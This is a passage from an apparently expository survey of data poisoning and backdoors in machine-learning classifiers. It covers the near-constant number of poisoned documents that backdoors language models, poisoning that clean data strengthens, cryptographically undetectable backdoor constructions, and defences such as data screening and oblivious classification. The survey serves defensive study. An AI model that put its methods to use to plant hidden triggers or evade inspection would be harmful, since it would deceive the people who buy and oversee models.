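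All these attackers needed to know which features the detector used. An earlier paper, *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, also assumed that the attacker knew the training data. It called this assumption generally unrealistic, but defended it as a worst-case analysis and noted that an attacker could collect similar data instead. White-box tests of evasion are justified by the same reasoning.

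### From input to training example

Both the spammer and the malware author only submit inputs, as an input-only threat model allows. Suppose an operator trains version $t$ of a classifier on data $D_t$, and then adds a submitted file $x'$ with whatever label $\ell(x')$ the labelling process gives it. The next version has the weights

$$\theta_{t+1} = M\big(D_t \cup \{(x', \ell(x'))\}\big),$$

where $M$ is the training procedure. The attacker chose only $x'$, but $x'$ has now helped to determine $\theta_{t+1}$. The input-only assumption can therefore be true of each version between two trainings and false of the classifier over a year.

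Evasion can also produce false labels. If new malware evades most of the antivirus engines in the pool, the service may label it harmless, and a detector trained on the service's labels will then learn to pass similar files. The same file would be both an adversarial example for the engines and a poisoned example for the detector.

The botnet detector of Drichel and colleagues was not retrained in this way, but its data was open to similar tampering. Anyone on the university network who knew about the recording could have added names to the harmless set by looking up ones that don't exist. Even with the team's cap on names from each algorithm, a single malware author could have supplied about 1 per cent of the data. That is close to the share that worked against SpamBayes and the malware detector, though nobody has shown that it would be enough here.

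An operator could avoid the problem by never retraining the detector, but it would then become less accurate over time, as a similar one did in tests by Lee and colleagues.

### How little poison is enough

Attackers can rarely control a fixed percentage of a data set that keeps growing. If a backdoor needs 1 per cent of the data, a company could make poisoning harder by collecting more clean examples. The largest experiment on this question used language models, and its result is evidence against that strategy.

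In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. The poisoned documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Each one contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random word fragments.

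The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text and 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's. The backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned documents, and more than 20 times as much clean text did not dilute their effect.

Producing gibberish is a crude and fairly harmless behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training companies do before releasing a model, but in a related experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor.

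Another of their experiments is closer to a security classifier. They trained an existing chat model to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a trigger, so the model essentially had to make a two-way decision. Here too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share, even when the team increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. It is unclear whether a few hundred files would be enough to poison a malware detector. Severi and colleagues kept their training set at 600,000 files, so the number and share of poisoned files rose together, and their results cannot separate the effects of the two.

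Adding clean data can even make poisoned data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that had been told to answer in German. Every request for a list contained the name Michael. The trained model never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 ordinary lists, whose requests contained other names or no name, and trained the original model on the mixture. This model answered in German for 72 per cent of the questions that mentioned Michael and for none of the others.

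Most of their experiments used language models, but one used a small classifier of handwritten digits. They put a white patch on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". The training set also contained correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. After training, the classifier classified 9.8 per cent of patched pictures of those four digits as 7. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5 per cent. The classifier still almost never made this mistake on pictures without a patch.

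Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a simple regression model. As an invented example, suppose the score for "7" on a patched picture of a low digit is $3a + b$, where $3a$ comes from the digit's shape and $b$ from the patch. Training fits this score to 1 while keeping the weights small, as most training methods tend to do. The pair with the smallest $a^2 + b^2$ is $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$. Most of the score then comes from the shape, so a patch on some other digit adds only 0.1. Now add low digits without a patch, which should score 0. Then $a$ must be 0 and $b$ must be 1, so the patch alone produces a "7" on any digit.

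With clean pictures in the training data, the classifier learned to associate the false labels with the patch rather than the shape. A company that tests a suspicious batch by training a model on it alone could therefore find nothing wrong, then create a working backdoor by mixing the batch with its own good data.

### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

A poisoner depends on training to pick up the intended pattern. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a supplier who delivers a finished model can do much more. In its example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company wants to secretly sell applicants a service that guarantees approval of any application by making a tiny change to it.

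They define a backdoor as two procedures. One produces a classifier $\tilde h$ and a secret key, and the other uses the key to turn any input $x$ into a nearby input $x'$ that $\tilde h$ classifies the opposite way. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell $\tilde h$ from a classifier $h$ that an honest supplier would have produced, except with a negligible advantage over guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They prove two main results, which differ in what the customer can see.

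The first result covers any classifier, but only customers who submit inputs and look at the answers. It uses digital signatures, which let the holder of a private key sign a message so that anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, while nobody else can forge one. The supplier trains an ordinary classifier $h$ and adds a component that treats part of each input as a message $w$, one bit as the desired answer $y$, and the remaining bits as a signature $\sigma$:

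$$\tilde h(w, y, \sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w, y) \\ h(w, y, \sigma) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In a loan application, the signature could sit in the last digits of the amounts. Ordinary applications contain no valid signature, so the two classifiers agree on them. A customer who found an input on which they differ would have forged a signature. If forgery is infeasible, then finding the backdoor through any choice of queries is also infeasible. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of cryptography already relies on this assumption.

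A customer who has the weights can't find a triggering input either, but may notice the component that checks signatures. The paper does not try to hide this component, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) reports that inspecting the weights easily reveals it.

The second result holds against customers who can see everything, including the weights and the training data, but it covers a much narrower class of models. The main example is a network with one hidden layer, which computes

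$$h(x) = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)\Big).$$

An honest supplier draws the numbers in each $g_i$ at random from a bell curve, leaves them fixed, and trains only the output weights $w_i$. The dishonest supplier follows the same procedure on the same data but cheats when drawing the $g_i$:

1. The supplier picks a secret pattern $s$ that is zero in most positions.
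2. The supplier draws each $g_i$ so that $g_i \cdot s$ is very close to a whole number plus one half, while $g_i$ otherwise looks like an honest draw.
3. The supplier trains the output weights honestly and delivers the model.
4. To reverse the answer on any input $x$, the supplier submits $x + s$.

Adding $s$ to $x$ shifts the angle of each cosine by half a turn, plus some whole turns that make no difference. For example, if $g_i \cdot x + b_i$ is 0.1 and $g_i \cdot s$ is 2.5, the cosine is 0.81 before the change and −0.81 after it. Every term in the sum changes sign, so the sum does too, and the classifier gives the opposite answer.

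The customer holds all the $g_i$ and could expose the supplier by finding $s$, or merely by showing that the numbers are not ordinary random draws. The proof shows that an efficient method for doing either would also solve certain lattice problems, which concern grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers and base new encryption standards on them. A similar construction for a more common type of one-hidden-layer network relies on a different hardness assumption.

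Anyone who sees both $x$ and $x + s$ can subtract one from the other and use $s$ on any input, which is a drawback for the white-box backdoor's owner. The signature-based backdoor avoids this because seeing signed inputs doesn't help anyone forge new signatures.

### What reading the weights can certify

The white-box theorem implies that any efficient test of these networks must pass backdoored models with almost the same probability as honestly trained ones, since otherwise it could be used to tell them apart. A test that never certifies a backdoored model as robust must therefore reject nearly every honest one too. This applies even if the honest training method guarantees that its models have no adversarial examples.

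A white-box test can still show that a model is fragile by finding an input that fools it. But if the supplier is untrusted, failing to find one is weak evidence that the model is robust, because the supplier may hold a key that makes the search easy. With full read access, the tester can see what the model computes but not how the supplier chose its parameters. The maximum over $A(x)$ may therefore be 1 even though every efficient search without the key finds only values well below that.

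Later work has weakened one part of this conclusion and strengthened others. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the 2022 paper left open whether outsiders could fool the model just as well without the key. Outsiders can do so efficiently for the cosine network, so although the backdoor is still undetectable, the key gives its owner no real advantage over an ordinary attacker.

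They also prove that, for deeper networks whose first layer is random and fixed, even a test with unlimited computing power would do only slightly better than guessing. For these networks, however, the secret lets the supplier find very different inputs that produce almost identical outputs, rather than similar inputs that produce different ones.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) studied models closer to the ones people download. They hid a faint pattern in the last layers of trained image classifiers and covered it with random noise. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked more than 93 per cent of the time, and three existing detectors did little better than guessing. They prove that nobody can efficiently distinguish the backdoored model from a copy of the original with similar noise added. Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training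 would not produce such a noisy copy. Their own method uses directions that the network has already learned, but they only conjecture that it is undetectable.

| Backdoor | Models | Who cannot find it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures (2022) | Any classifier | Customers who can only send queries | Inspecting the weights may reveal it |
| Cosine network (2022) | One random hidden layer | Customers with the weights | Outsiders can fool the model without the key |
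| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | Customers with the weights | Compares the model with a noisy copy |
| Eggen and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | Customers with the weights | A conjecture, not a proof |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a random first layer | Customers with the weights and unlimited computing power | Makes different inputs look alike |

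None of these results concerns malware or phishing detectors. They show that inspecting a model's weights is not a generally reliable way to find a backdoor, but they do not show that any particular commercial detector has one.

The theorems also depend on powers that an ordinary poisoner lacks. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, anyone with as many labelled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. If the trigger is too hard to learn, poisoning cannot install the backdoor. Citing Kerckhoffs's principle, Kaneko assumes that the defender knows the training procedure and everything else except the rule that defines the trigger.

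Kaneko's argument leaves a practical problem, because a defender who has never seen the trigger has no examples of it. The argument concerns reconstructing a backdoor, and a backdoor could still go unnoticed. It also covers poisoning through false labels, so it does not directly apply to Severi and colleagues' attack, which used only correct labels. But it does distinguish the poisoner from the supplier, who can hide a key in the random numbers or the weights, which the argument does not cover.

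### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The 2022 paper shows that a customer who can't detect a backdoor can also fail completely to remove it by training the model a little further. A supplier can combine three copies of a network and output the majority answer. Changing any single weight alters at most one copy, so the majority answer stays the same. The gradient with respect to every weight is therefore zero, and further training by gradient descent changes nothing. Choudhary and colleagues did not use this construction in their experiments, and further training weakened the backdoor in some models but not reliably.

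A customer can also average the model's answers over several copies of each input, each with random noise added. This works if the backdoor needs only a small change to the input, because the noise masks that change. However, a supplier who knows how much noise the customer will add can design a backdoor that needs a larger change. The supplier can also corrupt the model's answers for a whole neighbourhood of inputs, so that the average is wrong. With malware, the attacker may change a file in any way that leaves it working, so the customer has no natural limit on which to base the amount of noise.

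Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, found a way around this for some tasks. They compare it to washing hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone has seen them. The defense avoids running the model on the suspicious input. Their first example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers on some inputs. To add 3 and 5 safely, the user picks a random number, say 4, and uses the program to compute $3 + 4$ and $5 - 4$, then to add the results, 7 and 1, which gives 8. Corrupting the program's answer to $3 + 5$ would not have helped an attacker, because the user never entered that sum. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

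To classify an input, the customer queries the model on random inputs that each look like ordinary data, then combines the answers to work out the label. A backdoor can affect only a small share of ordinary inputs without reducing the model's accuracy, so the random inputs will usually not trigger it. The method doesn't require access to the weights or depend on the supplier being honest.

The method needs the correct answers to follow a known mathematical pattern, since otherwise the customer could not combine them. The proofs cover answers that are close to a linear function or a polynomial, and a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. The toy ransomware score $2a - b$ would qualify, but the difference between real malware and real software is probably not so regular. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such methods could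 work in practice.

More practical methods usually need some information about the backdoor. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), for example, removes backdoors from language models by editing their weights, but someone must identify the trigger first.

### Screening data and checking suppliers

An operator who trains a classifier can inspect the data before using it. Nelson and colleagues tested a simple rule called Reject On Negative Impact. It trains a small filter on 20 messages, with and without a new message, and compares the mistakes each version makes on 50 others. It repeats this five times and discards the new message if adding it does too much harm. The rule discarded every dictionary message and no ordinary spam. But it could not recognise messages aimed at one future email, because they did not visibly worsen the filter's classification of the 50 test messages.

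They also tried adjusting the filter's thresholds to match the shifted scores. This kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but the filter then marked almost all the spam as "unsure", even when the attack made up only 1 per cent of the mail.

Severi and colleagues tried three ways of removing watermarked files from the training data. The most successful was an isolation forest, which flags points that are easy to separate from the rest. The table shows its results when the attacker had poisoned 6,000 files using the 17 editable features. The conspicuous watermark used rare feature values, while the stealthy one used a combination already common in harmless programs. "Caught" is the share of watermarked malware that the detector recognised.

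| Detector and watermark | Caught before screening | Caught after screening | Poisoned files removed | Harmless files removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, conspicuous | 59.4% | 99.2% | 6,000 | 11,184 |
| Decision trees, stealthy | 83.2% | 83.7% | 204 | 8,927 |
| Neural network, conspicuous | 41.0% | 99.99% | 6,000 | 14,512 |
| Neural network, stealthy | 84.6% | 80.3% | 175 | 13,289 |

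Screening nearly eliminated the conspicuous attack but had almost no effect on the stealthy one. The stealthy attack was much weaker even before screening, so the attacker gave up strength to avoid notice. Another of the three methods removed only 904 of the stealthy files from the neural network's data, but raised detection to 96.9 per cent. It also discarded 45,000 harmless files, or 15 per cent of those in the training set.

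These results probably overstate how well a defender would do. The isolation forest worked only when the team restricted it to the 32 most important features, on the assumption that the attacker would target them. When it used all the features, it found about 1 per cent of the poisoned files. The attackers also had not designed their watermarks to evade it, and as earlier sections showed, defences often fail once attackers adapt to them.

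Given what Clarke and colleagues found, screening examples one at a time can also miss a backdoor, because a small trial set may lack the clean examples that would bring it out. Operators should therefore also test the model trained on the full mixture, though this can only reveal triggers that the testers think to try.

An operator can limit each source's influence on training without having to recognise poisoned examples. It can cap the share of examples from any one source, as Drichel and colleagues did for each algorithm, or give more weight to files from its own vetted collection. The experiments above don't measure how well these limits work. A cap would make an attacker create more accounts or more families of malware, which may be easy. If a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough, as it was for language models, a percentage cap also protects less as the data set grows.

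Buyers of finished models need different controls, because the hashes that expose bit-flips can't reveal a backdoor that the supplier put in the original file. If the customer already has a trusted copy of the original model, comparing it with the supplied file would expose later changes like those made by Choudhary and colleagues.

A supplier can also prove cryptographically that it ran an agreed training procedure on agreed data. In the cosine network, though, the supplier did run the agreed procedure and cheated only on the random numbers. The 2022 paper therefore recommends that the customer provide the random numbers, or that both sides generate them jointly so that neither controls them. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. This approach suits a customer who knows exactly what to train and is only renting computers. A company that buys a malware detector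 usually wants the supplier's expertise as well, and has no agreed procedure to check the supplier against.
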